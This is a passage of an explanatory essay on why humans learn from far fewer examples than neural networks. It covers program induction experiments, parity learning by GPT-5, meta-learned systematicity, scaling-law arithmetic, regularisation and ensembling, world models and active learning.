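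This criticism is mostly right, but the tenfold saving on short strings still holds. The network favoured better generalisations than an ordinary one did, so in the terms used here, McCoy and Griffiths gave it an inductive bias, but not a full prior over rules. They also found that their method worked less well on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

A different method does work on transformers. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained models on sequences of patterns on a 12-by-12 grid. Each cell is in one of ten states, and a rule determines its next state from the cells around it. Every sequence uses a new random rule, so the model can predict the next pattern only by working out the rule from the earlier ones. After 164 million tokens, they trained the models in the ordinary way on text, mathematics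 or code.

The models trained first on grid patterns ended with perplexity about 4% to 6% lower than models that started from random weights. The models that started from random weights needed up to 1.6 times as much data to reach the same level. Training on grids also helped more than an extra 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. For code, the most useful grids had fairly simple rules, perhaps because code is quite repetitive.

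Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that relate each token to earlier ones. After the grid training, the models had 22 times as many components that match the current pattern to earlier occurrences of it. This matching is an important part of in-context learning. The grids contain no facts about the world, so the models must have learned something about how to find rules.

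But a factor of 1.6 is much smaller than the factor of 80 to 690 estimated earlier for MoonBit. On HumanEval, grid training made no statistically significant difference. Lee and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion weights, so the effect on the largest models is unknown.

### Trained models know a lot too

Patel's remark about the hundred professors is still the strongest objection, because pretrained models already have extensive prior knowledge. The model that Giagnorio and colleagues trained on MoonBit had already learned similar languages, so it should have been like the programmer with ten choices left. But after training on nearly all the public MoonBit code, it still failed about half of the simple problems.

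Byrnes makes a similar point about driving. Nobody can take a general learning program, give it the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. Byrnes argues that if this were possible, someone would have done it, because it would be far easier than what self-driving companies do now. Knoche thinks one obstacle is that such a model would be too big for a car's computer.

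Knoche answers the general objection mainly by pointing to in-context learning. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar software library correctly after reading its documentation once. The coding agents that mastered esoteric languages from a short manual fit this reply, since they relied on much prior knowledge but needed very little new material.

The same kind of model can need little data when it learns in context and a lot when it learns by changing its weights. Prior knowledge can't explain that difference, because the model starts with the same knowledge in both cases. The reason may be that pretraining prepares a model only for learning in context. To predict each token, the model has to use the text before it, but nothing in pretraining tests how well it would learn from a few more weight updates.

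McCoy and Griffiths trained their network for that, and it then learned new languages from a tenth of the usual number of examples by changing its weights. Ordinary pretraining didn't work well. Their network was small and its languages had at most ten symbols, so we don't know whether the same preparation would let a large model learn MoonBit from a few thousand lines of code.

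## Do people need fewer examples because they look for rules?

Adults who have never programmed often need fewer than eight examples to work out a hidden rule for changing a list of numbers. People probably need less data partly because they look for a short rule that covers every case, while a neural network adjusts many weights until its predictions fit. But some networks have learned to work out rules from a few examples, and language models can write rules as programs.

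Take the list comprehension, a Python construct that builds one list from another. Suppose a learner sees two examples:

```
[x * 2 for x in [1, 2, 3]]   gives   [2, 4, 6]
[x + 1 for x in [5, 8]]      gives   [6, 9]
```

Someone looking for a rule might conclude that Python does the calculation on the left once for each item on the right and collects the answers. That rule covers text as well as numbers, so the learner could immediately use it to put a list of names into capitals. A learner that only matches patterns would learn something vaguer, perhaps that a list of slightly larger numbers usually follows text like this. Because both examples use numbers and call the item `x`, it would need more examples, with other names and other kinds of data, to learn that neither detail matters.

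Looking for rules makes a learner quick to generalise, but a rule learner can go wrong too. In both examples the new list is as long as the old one, so "the length never changes" seems safe to add to the rule. But `[x for x in [1, 2, 3] if x > 1]` gives `[2, 3]`, which is shorter than the original list.

### Learning by finding a short program

Program induction turns this idea into a procedure. *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that changes [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. The learner starts with a language of basic operations, or primitives, such as taking the first item of a list, taking the rest, and checking whether a list is empty. These are enough to write a program that outputs the first item twice, then repeats this on the rest of the list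 until nothing is left.

A program that stored the examples would fit them as well as one that captures the rule, so the learner needs a reason to prefer the rule. The usual choice is to favour short programs. If the language has ten equally likely symbols, a program of L symbols has a prior probability of about 10^−L, so a 15-symbol program is 10^25 times more probable a priori than a 40-symbol table of examples. *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example* (Muggleton, 2023) describes a system that favours specific programs as well as short ones, and can learn some fairly complex programs from a single example.

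The hard part is searching for the rule, because there are so many candidates. Ten symbols can form 10^20 different strings of length 20, and a computer checking a million a second would take about three million years to check them all.

Reusing parts makes the search shorter. The system in *DreamCoder* (2020) alternates between solving problems and two "sleep" phases. In one phase, it looks for useful pieces in the programs it has found and adds them to its language. In the other, it trains a neural network on problems it has made up to predict which pieces a new problem will need. If a piece of eight symbols becomes one new symbol, a 20-symbol program that contains it shrinks to 13 symbols, and the number of candidates falls from 10^20 to 11^13, or about 35 trillion. The same computer could check those in about a year. Programmers do something similar when they put code they keep rewriting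 into a function.

### How many examples people needed

Rule and colleagues tested 392 people on 250 list functions. Each person played ten rounds, each with a different function. Eleven times per round, the player saw a list, typed a guess at what the function would do to it, and then saw the right answer. The researchers counted a function as learned once every later answer was correct.

Nearly everyone learned the doubling function within three examples. A harder function takes the third, second and first items, then the number 4, then the fifth and seventh items. About half the players never worked it out, and the rest usually needed three to five examples. For 54% of functions, at least half the players had the rule within eight trials. (The researchers had excluded 106 other people for rushing or giving careless answers, but a repeat of the study that excluded only one person gave similar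 results.)

Programming experience made little difference to accuracy. People with none got 49% of their answers right, and people with substantial experience got 53%. So people don't seem to learn this kind of rule-finding from programming, though rule-finding may help them when they start to program.

Rule and colleagues then compared people with several learning programs on 100 of the functions. Their own program, MPL, searches over metaprograms, which are programs that revise other programs. For the doubling function, it first copies the examples into a program as they stand. A second operation splits each example into one step and a smaller version of the same problem:

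```
F [1, 3, 9, 7]  =  1, 1, then F [3, 9, 7]
F [3, 9, 7]     =  3, 3, then F [9, 7]
```

A third operation lines these up, keeps what they share and replaces what differs with variables. The result is the general rule F [x, rest] = x, x, then F [rest]. MPL reaches this rule in a few large steps because it works backwards from the data, while most search programs make small changes and test whether the fit improves.

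With 500,000 search steps per trial, both MPL and an older program called Fleet learned about as quickly as people. With 5,000 steps, MPL learned at least 84% as many functions, while Fleet's results fell sharply. Even with only 20 steps, MPL performed within the human range. That matters because people usually answered in about 15 seconds, which might leave time for only a few dozen conscious guesses.

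The neural networks did worse. RobustFill, which trained for three days on about 1.6 million random programs, scored at or below the bottom quarter of people. OpenAI's Codex roughly matched that bottom quarter, but it dates from 2021 and had to write its answer in one attempt without testing it.

MPL also predicted fairly well which functions people would find hard. In MPL, the harder function above is difficult because its program is longer, and a learner needs more examples to justify a longer program. But MPL got no answers right on 12 of the 100 functions. These included finding the largest number and reversing a list, and people got well over half of their answers right on both. All 12 need a kind of repetition that MPL mostly had no operation for. Rule and colleagues chose MPL's operations by hand and chose many of the functions to suit them, so MPL is better evidence that the right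 operations make rules easy to find than that people use those particular operations.

### Language models as a source of guesses

A language model can replace the hand-picked operations. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 suggest rules in English and write each one as a Python program. Their system then kept the rules that fitted the examples and favoured those with short descriptions. With five suggestions at a time, it matched people's accuracy across the 250 functions far better than MPL did with 500,000 steps. Without this checking, GPT-4 did not solve the problems or match people.

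Piriyakulkij and colleagues' system also makes some of the mistakes people make. In one experiment, people saw numbers one at a time and said which others belonged with them. After 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39, they tended to stick with "numbers around 30". When 31 came near the end, they settled on multiples of three and ignored it. An ideal Bayesian learner would reach the same conclusion in either order, but a learner that can hold only a few rules in mind may already have dropped the right one. The system showed the same order effect as people.

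Five suggestions can be enough because GPT-4 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text about lists, numbers and programs, so the search is short only if we don't count that pretraining.

Even with that preparation, finding the right idea can take many guesses. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) matched human performance on the 100 functions. They had a model write 64 guesses in English, condense them to eight, and then write and revise programs for each. This could take 257 calls to the model for one problem, and in more than half of the trials none of the 64 guesses was right. Asking GPT-4o for a program directly worked less well.

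We can't conclude from any of this that people have programs in their heads. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) found that language models predicted how people learn logical rules at least as well as the best models built on explicit rules did.

### A rule with no partial credit

The parity problem shows how badly gradient training, which makes small corrections to a network's weights, can do even when a short rule exists. Each example is a row of 0s and 1s with a label. The label is 1 if a few positions, which the learner doesn't know, contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are 2 and 5, the row 0 1 1 0 0 has the label 1, and 0 1 1 0 1 has the label 0.

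Now suppose the learner guesses positions 2 and 4. The guess is half right, but it gives the correct label only when positions 4 and 5 match, which is half the time. A completely wrong guess does just as well. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that a learner can't tell from its accuracy which positions it has right until it has all of them. Gradient training depends on small improvements in accuracy or confidence, and here there are almost none.

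The examples contain enough information to identify the positions that count. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions out of 100, and each example rules out about half of the wrong ones. After 54 examples, the chance that any wrong choice still fits is below one in a thousand. If the labels contain no mistakes, a learner can find the answer quickly without checking all 17 trillion choices, because each example is an equation about which positions count, and there is a standard method for solving simultaneous equations.

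Networks can solve small versions of this problem. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network to find up to 4 secret positions among 30. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly, although measurements inside the networks showed steady progress throughout. In theory, the number of training steps needed to find k positions among n grows roughly as n^k, which is 810,000 for 4 among 30 and 10^20 for 10 among 100.

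In *LLM-ERM*, Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) tried the larger version. They gave 100 labelled examples to GPT-5 and let it write up to five Python programs. They picked the program that made the fewest mistakes on another 100 examples, for a total of 200. For comparison, they trained a network with 75 million weights on 100,000 examples. The table shows the percentage of correct labels on new inputs of 100 symbols, where guessing scores 50%. "With tools" means that GPT-5 could run code while it worked.

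| Task | Trained network, 100,000 examples | GPT-5 giving labels, with tools | GPT-5 writing programs, no tools | GPT-5 writing programs, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 10 secret positions | 51 | 79 | 50 | 100 |
| Parity in a cellular automaton (a row of cells updated by a fixed rule) | 50 | 46 | 50 | 100 |
| Is the number prime? | 60 | 62 | 53 | 100 |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | not tested | 56 | 64 | 81 |
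| Parity of a scrambled code (SHA-256) | not tested | 46 | 50 | 50 |

The trained network got all of its 100,000 training examples right but did little better than guessing on new ones, except on the cellular automaton with inputs of 20 symbols, where it scored 99.9%. This network was small, but networks with over a billion weights also stayed near 50% on parity when Singhal and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 200 examples.

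In a recorded run, GPT-5 solved parity by trying simple rules first, then switching to simultaneous equations to find the ten positions. When it couldn't run code, it did no better than the trained network. It also scored lower when asked for labels instead of a program, even with the same tools.

Prior knowledge accounts for some of the success. GPT-5 could already test whether a number is prime, so it only had to recognise that the labels had to do with primes. Adding 47 before the primality test makes the program barely longer, yet GPT-5's score fell to 81%. The scrambled code also comes from a fairly short program, and every method failed on it. If a model has a chance p of suggesting a good program on each try, the chance of getting at least one in five independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^5. That is 97% when p is a half, and practically zero when the model's prior knowledge gives no hint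 of the rule.

Parity is also a poor model of learning a programming language. A network that has learned only that many lines end in semicolons predicts code a little better, so gradient training can improve it in small steps. People aren't especially good at parity either, since hardly anyone could find ten positions among a hundred by looking at the examples. A person would need the algebra and a computer, much as GPT-5 did.

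### Networks that learn to combine rules

Networks trained in the right way can also generalise from a few examples without writing a program. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that people's thoughts are systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". They thought neural networks did not explain why.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested people on a small invented language. Words such as "dax" and "wif" stand for coloured circles, and other words stand for actions on those circles. If "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles. People saw 14 examples, including two for each of the three action words used without the others, and then interpreted new combinations with 80.7% accuracy.

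Lake and Baroni trained the network, which had 1.4 million weights, on 100,000 small problems. Each problem had its own invented language, so the network could do well only by working out the meanings from the examples it was given. Its weights then stayed fixed during the test, and it got 82.4% right. On a similar test of using one new verb in combinations, a standard network with ordinary training was wrong 99% of the time, while one trained on this kind of problem was wrong 0.2% of the time.

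Lake and Baroni deliberately included typical human mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people made them, so the network's close match to people's scores is less impressive than it looks. The network could score higher when it always gave its most probable answer, and in the best of ten training runs it then got everything right.

Its learning was also narrow. Networks with this kind of practice failed completely on standard tests that required longer outputs or new sentence structures. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found that Lake and Baroni's model struggles with rules even slightly different from those in its training and is inconsistent on many rules of the kind it did practise. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) reached a similar conclusion.

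This criticism is strong, because someone who had grasped "repeat three times" would have no trouble with "repeat nine times". But people may depend on practice as well. The review *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) raises the possibility that human systematicity also comes from a method of learning that the brain acquired through earlier experience. The adults in Lake and Baroni's experiment had spent decades combining words, and programming students have usually spent years on arithmetic and algebra.

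There is therefore no sharp line between rule learners and pattern learners. A network can acquire something like a rule through practice. When a coding agent writes a Python generator for Brainfuck, it saves an exact rule in a file, whether or not its weights encode that rule.

### When people choose the examples

People quickly learn rules from examples but are not always good at choosing examples for a machine. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked 39 people to teach a computer six simple list operations, with up to ten examples for each. They gave each person's examples to five program-writing systems, including MPL and a language model, and kept the best result. The table shows average accuracy against a baseline of 50%.

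| Operation | Teachers with no computing background | Teachers with a computing background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last item | 89% | 93% |
| Count the items | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number to the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest number | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first k items | 92% | 66% |
| Say whether the list is in order | 85% | 74% |

An expert who knew how the systems worked also wrote a set of examples, and with these at least one system scored 100% on every operation. The expert used fewer examples than the other teachers. Three were enough for finding the largest number, while the others gave nearly seven on average. So the problem was mostly which examples people chose.

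Their examples tended to be short and tidy. One person taught "return the last item" with two lists of four items, and a system learned to return the fourth item, which was simpler to express in its language. The expert used a single list of six, because "the sixth item" takes longer to express than "the last". Another person taught "in order" with these examples:

```
[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]  true        [5, 4, 3, 2, 1]  false
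[0, 0, 0, 0, 1]  true        [1, 0, 0, 0, 0]  false
```

A system concluded that a list is in order if its second number is at least as large as its first. Given just two examples, the systems did better on randomly generated lists than on people's lists. A computing background made no significant difference to how well people taught. Some mistakes occurred because a few people misread the task and taught a different operation.

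### Assumptions and explanations

Most people would see at once that those four lists are about order. They would assume that the teacher chose the lists to be helpful, which makes the choice itself evidence. Suppose the rule were "the second number is at least as large as the first", and the teacher picked a random list of five different numbers that obeyed it. Only one such list in 60 would be completely in order. If the rule were "in order", every list the teacher could pick would be. So if the learner assumes that the teacher set out to show a list that obeys the rule, [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] raises the odds of "in order" over the other rule by a factor of 60. A system that checks only whether a rule gives the right labels can't use this list to choose between the two rules, because both label it true.

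Hocquette and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths in which human teachers also chose examples deliberately. The teachers preferred examples that showed what was typical of a category and how far it extended, and these choices improved learning. Such examples may work well for people but fail with a machine that doesn't assume they were chosen deliberately. The systems might have done better if their teachers could have seen the wrong rule and added an example to correct it, as a classroom teacher can.

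Explanations can reduce the need for examples even further. Hocquette and colleagues described each operation to the teachers in one sentence, which most of them understood, but gave the systems only the examples. In Rule and colleagues' study, half the players never worked out the harder function from its examples, even though it can be described in one sentence, as it was above.

An explanation helps only if the learner already knows the words in it, which is one way a lifetime of language could let people learn from fewer examples later. Language models have learned the words too, but fine-tuning may waste much of this advantage. Developers who train a model on a manual adjust its weights to predict the manual's wording, and the model could improve at that without improving at following the rules the manual describes.

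None of these experiments compared people who received an explanation with people who received only examples, so they don't show how much of the human advantage comes from explanations. For programming it could be a lot, since Corbett and Anderson's Lisp students seemed to know about half the rules from reading, before they had used them. One sentence in a tutorial is enough to explain that a list comprehension can end with a condition, and someone who had read it wouldn't assume that the new list must be as long as the old one.

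## Would larger models or different training methods close the gap?

Under the best-known scaling law, even an infinitely large network would need about a seventh as much text as an ordinary one. Changes to training methods have cut the text needed by a factor of five to ten in small experiments. Leading models take in tens of thousands of times more text than people do, so these savings are much too small to close the gap in total data. They matter more for marginal data, where the gap is smaller.

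### What size alone can save

The scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who introduced a model called Chinchilla in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It has the same form as the formula for code given earlier:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited weights and data, A/N^α is the error due to limited size, and B/D^β is the error due to limited data.

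Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. A developer with a fixed budget will choose the N and D that make L smallest. At that point, adding 1% to N and taking 1% off D leaves L unchanged. The extra weights lower the size term by α% of itself and the lost tokens raise the data term by β% of itself, so

α × (A/N^α) = β × (B/D^β)

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are 1 + β/α times the data term. If N grows without limit, the size term disappears, and the data term can grow to take its place without changing L. Since the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the number of tokens can fall by a factor of

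(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, give a factor of 8.5. The factor of about 10 in *The data black hole at the center of AI* seems to come from this calculation. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found problems with the original fit, and their corrected exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 give 7.1. The code formula from Luo and colleagues gives only 5.

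Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected law, an infinitely large network would need about 190 billion tokens to reach the same error. That is nearly 700 times the 280 million tokens a person takes in by age 18 at Patel's rate. An infinitely large network trained on only 280 million tokens would have an error of 3.5, compared with Chinchilla's 2.0. An error of 3.5 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 33 equally likely tokens, and an error of 2.0 to choosing among seven.

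The factor of seven applies only to models that divide their computation optimally between weights and tokens, and leading models don't. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers overtrain them by up to 100 times relative to the law's recommendation, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If that means 100 times as many tokens per weight, such a model has a tenth of the recommended weights and ten times the recommended tokens for its computing budget. An infinitely large network could then match it with about 160 times less data, and returning to the recommended proportions accounts for a factor of 23 of that reduction. Patel's later essay therefore weakens the argument in the earlier one, but dividing the gap of 36,000 to 360,000 by 160 still leaves a factor of a few hundred to a few thousand.

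There are better reasons to distrust the limit. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models with up to about 16 billion weights, so applying it to infinitely large ones extrapolates far beyond the models they tested. Their models also mostly saw each token once and trained with ordinary settings, which suits a developer with plenty of text and limited computation. Someone with very little text would train on it many times and change the settings to discourage memorising. The limit therefore applies to one training recipe, and a different recipe would have its own values of A, B, α and β.

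It also measures next-token prediction, which people are bad at. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that even GPT-2 seems to do it better than people. A person might never reach Chinchilla's error, however much they read, in which case the ratio for this task would be undefined. Nobody knows what error a network would need to reach before it could reason or program like a person.

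### Networks the size of a brain

The human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, and Patel estimates that leading models have about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is equivalent to one weight, the brain is 20 times larger. But Branwen notes that many people read the neuroscience as implying that a synapse is equivalent to thousands of weights, so the table also includes a network 20,000 times larger. The table uses the corrected law and starts from a model with the recommended proportions.

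| Size compared with the starting model | Reduction in tokens needed | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4.1 times | 4.8 times as much |
| 20,000 times | 6.8 times | 2,900 times as much |
| No limit | 7.1 times | No limit |

If the scaling law holds for models that large, making the model 20 times larger achieves more than half of the possible reduction in training data, and further increases in size are hardly worthwhile.

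Some facts about brains also seem to be evidence against size as the explanation for the gap. Branwen mentions that people can do surprisingly well after losing half of their brain, if the loss happens early in development. Brain volume has only a small effect on intelligence. Chimpanzees' brains are less than a third the size of ours, yet chimpanzees often seem as ingenious as some people.

Yet the scaling law would predict roughly such a recovery for a learner with far more connections than data. With 100 trillion weights and 280 million tokens, the size term is 0.007 and the data term is 1.7. Halving the network would raise the size term to 0.008, too small a change to notice. The law is only an analogy for a brain, but a child's recovery may just mean that the child had more connections than necessary.

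Branwen proposes making spare connections useful by training an enormous network on a small, varied and heavily filtered collection of text, with a very high learning rate. Developers currently train a fairly large network on as much text as they can find. Sean Goedecke describes the idea as training a single model with a hundred trillion weights on a small dataset in the hope that it will "grok".

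Grokking is a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on new examples, which researchers first saw in small networks learning arithmetic. In one well-known case, a network got nearly all of its training examples right within about 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do as well on new ones. It had apparently memorised the answers first and learned the rule much later. Goedecke explains that a network with endless new text can keep improving by memorising more of it, while one that sees the same text repeatedly has to learn deeper patterns.

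A high learning rate might help the network get away from memorised answers. Imagine the error as a valley with the best value of a weight, w = 0, at the bottom:

error = ½ × c × w²

where c measures how sharply the sides curve upwards. The slope is c × w, so a training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηc) × w. If ηc is above 2, each step overshoots and lands further up the opposite side. With η = 0.1 and c = 30, for example, w goes from 1 to −2 to 4, and the network soon leaves the valley. It can settle only where c is below 20. This is the "catapult" in Branwen's title. The hope is that memorised solutions lie in narrow valleys and general rules in wide ones, which is a common idea in machine learning but far from proven.

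The proposal would explain why people forget almost all of their early childhood and why few can memorise a page of text, which a model does easily. In Branwen's account, brains give up memorising in exchange for generalising well. Some people with extraordinary memories have had trouble with abstraction. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian who seemed to remember everything, struggled to recognise faces because he remembered exactly how they had looked before.

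Many other theories could explain these facts, so Branwen's test would be more informative. Researchers would train models with several trillion weights for relatively few steps, while repeatedly raising and lowering a high learning rate. They would then test the models on hard examples in arithmetic and image recognition, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. If Branwen is right, these models should generalise much better than today's.

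The test would be expensive, and we could conclude little from poor early results, because Branwen expects such networks to perform badly until near the end of training. Grokking may also matter less than it seems to. With well-chosen settings, small networks can often learn a rule smoothly without memorising the answers first, so the long delay seen in grokking may only be a sign of bad settings.

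### Getting more from the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale in *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025). They used only 200 million tokens, a little less than a person takes in by age 18, and asked how low the error could go with unlimited computation.

The obvious first step is to train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a text are almost as good as the same amount of new text. With more passes, the benefit fades, and eventually the network memorises the text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

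Kim and colleagues delayed this by using about 30 times the usual weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × slope

Here λ is the strength of the decay, and the slope is the rate at which the error changes with that weight. A weight stays large only if training on the data keeps increasing it, which a pattern that recurs throughout the text will cause but the details of one sentence usually won't.

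They also trained several networks from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. Suppose one network gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.5. Their errors are 2.30 and 0.69, which average 1.50. The averaged prediction is 0.3, and its error is 1.20. The error of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the separate errors, and averaging helps most when the networks make different mistakes.

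Kim and colleagues estimated that combining these methods with larger networks could match the standard recipe with 5.2 times less data. They then trained a network one-eighth the size of the whole group to imitate it, and this smaller network kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. So the extra computation is mostly needed for training, and running the finished model needn't take much.

These results partly support Branwen, because large networks trained on little text with strong regularisation (anything that discourages memorising) learned more from each token. But the error fell smoothly towards a limit as the networks grew, with no sudden jump in understanding. Kim and colleagues' networks were thousands of times smaller than the ones Branwen has in mind, so these results don't rule out a jump at a larger size.

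A contest called NanoGPT Slowrun has gone further with similar methods. Feedbagel's *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training* reports that a group of networks with 1.8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens, matched the performance a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach. Together the networks had 18 billion weights, or 180 for every token. That is 3,600 times as many weights per token as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, which is about one weight for every 20 tokens.

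The tenfold saving may not last at larger scales. A summary of the project, *NanoGPT Slowrun*, reports that the advantage over a single model shrinks as the amount of data grows, and that some readers doubted it would hold for models with 7 billion weights or more. Kim and colleagues predict from their own scaling laws that their saving would persist with more data, but this is also an extrapolation. A billion tokens' worth of learning is still less than the 2.5 to 5 billion tokens that in-context learning needs, according to evidence cited by the BabyLM organisers.

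Developers can also use a model to write more training text. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) paired related documents in a collection and trained a model to write the second of each pair after reading the first. The model then wrote a large number of new documents, and another model trained on these together with the originals. This worked better than repeating the originals and gave roughly half the improvement of training on 20 times as much real text. The new documents contain no outside facts, so the benefit presumably comes from spelling out connections that the original collection left implicit. A student does something similar by rewriting lecture notes in their own words.

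Choosing better text is another option, but it has limits. Patel and Han trained small models using each year's public recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better collections cut the computation needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. These figures don't show how many tokens were saved, since a developer can use computation for either weights or tokens. Better text also makes each sample more useful without making the network a better learner. Patel and Han add that very strict filtering leaves so little text that a model must train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower quality.

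Another result from Kim and colleagues is the most relevant to adding a programming language to a trained model. They gave a pretrained model extra training on mathematical text, and their methods needed 17.5 times less of it than the usual approach. The model that learned MoonBit from all the available files used an estimated 80 to 690 times as many tokens as a programmer would. With the same saving, it would use 5 to 40 times as many. Nobody has tried these methods on MoonBit, though, and the real saving would probably be smaller because Giagnorio and colleagues had already trained on their files five times.

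### Practising in imagination

A program can also learn more from its experience by building a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the result of an action. It then trains inside the simulator and needs fewer attempts at the real task. EfficientZero V2 used this idea to learn Atari games in two hours of play.

Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap describe in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), took it much further. They trained it on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing Minecraft:

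1. It learned to predict the next image on the screen from the previous images and the player's actions.
2. It learned to imitate the players, and to predict when an action would complete a task such as collecting wood.
3. It practised those tasks inside its own simulator, and training made the successful sequences of actions more probable.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. In the test it had to find a diamond, which can take more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and it succeeded in 0.7% of its hour-long attempts. It was the first program to find a diamond after learning only from recordings, and it used about a hundredth as much data as OpenAI's earlier program.

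Dreamer 4 trained on 2,500 hours of Minecraft, more than a year of full-time play, so it learned the game from more experience than people need. But its simulator learned most of what the players' actions do even when the researchers supplied those actions for only 100 of the hours.

Byrnes objects to counting only real experience when we compare people with machines. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, played about 40 million games against itself. If it had needed only 100 games on a real board and had imagined the rest, Byrnes would find that interesting but would still regard the 40 million as an important fact about how it learns. People can't add to their total experience this way, because someone playing chess in their head isn't paying much attention to anything else.

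Byrnes is right if we want to compare learning methods. A person is awake for about 105,000 hours by the age of 18 and has to fit both real and imagined experience into them, while a program has no such limit. Sleep complicates this a little, because recordings show that rats' brains replay a run through a maze several times faster than it happened. If people do the same, they may get more practice than we'd estimate from their waking hours, but Byrnes doesn't think we run huge numbers of unconscious simulations.

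Imagined practice in a world model takes computing power but doesn't add to the MoonBit code a developer has to collect. However, world models would help less with programming than with robots. A learned simulator is useful when real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous, and running a short program is none of these. The interpreter already shows exactly what a program does. Models lack good code to learn from in a rare language, and a simulator of the interpreter wouldn't supply any.

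### Choosing what to learn next

People usually have some choice in what they learn next, while pretraining gives a model text that other people wrote for other purposes. In theory, a learner who chooses its own examples, which is called active learning, can need far fewer of them. Suppose a language limits the length of variable names to some number from 1 to 1,023. A learner who tries a name of 512 characters can rule out half the possibilities, and nine more tests chosen in the same way will find the exact limit. A learner who sees names of random lengths, each marked valid or invalid, needs about 1,500 examples on average before both the longest valid length and the shortest invalid one turn up.

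To reduce its error to ε, a learner needs a number of examples that grows roughly as 1/ε if they are random and as log(1/ε) if it chooses them. Branwen accepts that a reduction this large could account for the entire gap between people and networks, but doubts that it does, because children don't seem to choose very well. They often watch the same video hundreds of times. As a child, Branwen spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a game to hear the sound he made when he died. Children exploring a new game or computer often seem to act almost at random, and an adult who planned each step would learn faster.

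Some repetition may be useful. Coral's network needed 25 to 30 exposures to each day's speech, and a child who watches a video for the tenth time may notice something new in it. But the five-thousandth repetition of a sound effect can't have taught Branwen much, and children learn to talk despite spending much of their time on such repetition. Careful choice of examples is therefore unlikely to be the main reason they learn language from so little of it.

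Being able to test a guess could matter more for adults who are learning to program. Someone unsure whether a list can hold both text and numbers can type one line and find out. The coding agents that mastered Brainfuck could also run tests without limit, which is probably one reason they did so well. A model can't run tests during pretraining.

Learners who work on their own attempts also get feedback on their own mistakes. A model that only imitates good programs gets few examples of how to recover from a bad start, because good programmers seldom leave bad starts in their finished code. Trial-and-error training fixes this but provides little information. Each pass or fail gives at most one bit, so 16 attempts at a problem give at most 16 bits, however long the programs are. An error message with a line number gives more, and a teacher's explanation of the mistake gives even more.

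Developers can imitate a teacher by having a stronger model evaluate every token of a weaker model's attempt. This gives the weaker model detailed feedback on its own mistakes, but only if the stronger model can already program in the language. In 2025, there may have been no such model for MoonBit.

### The loss record of 2026

All of these methods are public, and the leading laboratories may have better secret ones. OpenAI gave some idea of its progress in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported how well the company's pretrained models predict a fixed set of code from its own projects, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Pachocki wanted AI developers to adopt such measurements as a basis for shared safety limits.

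Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(q), the same error as before. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) puts it at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

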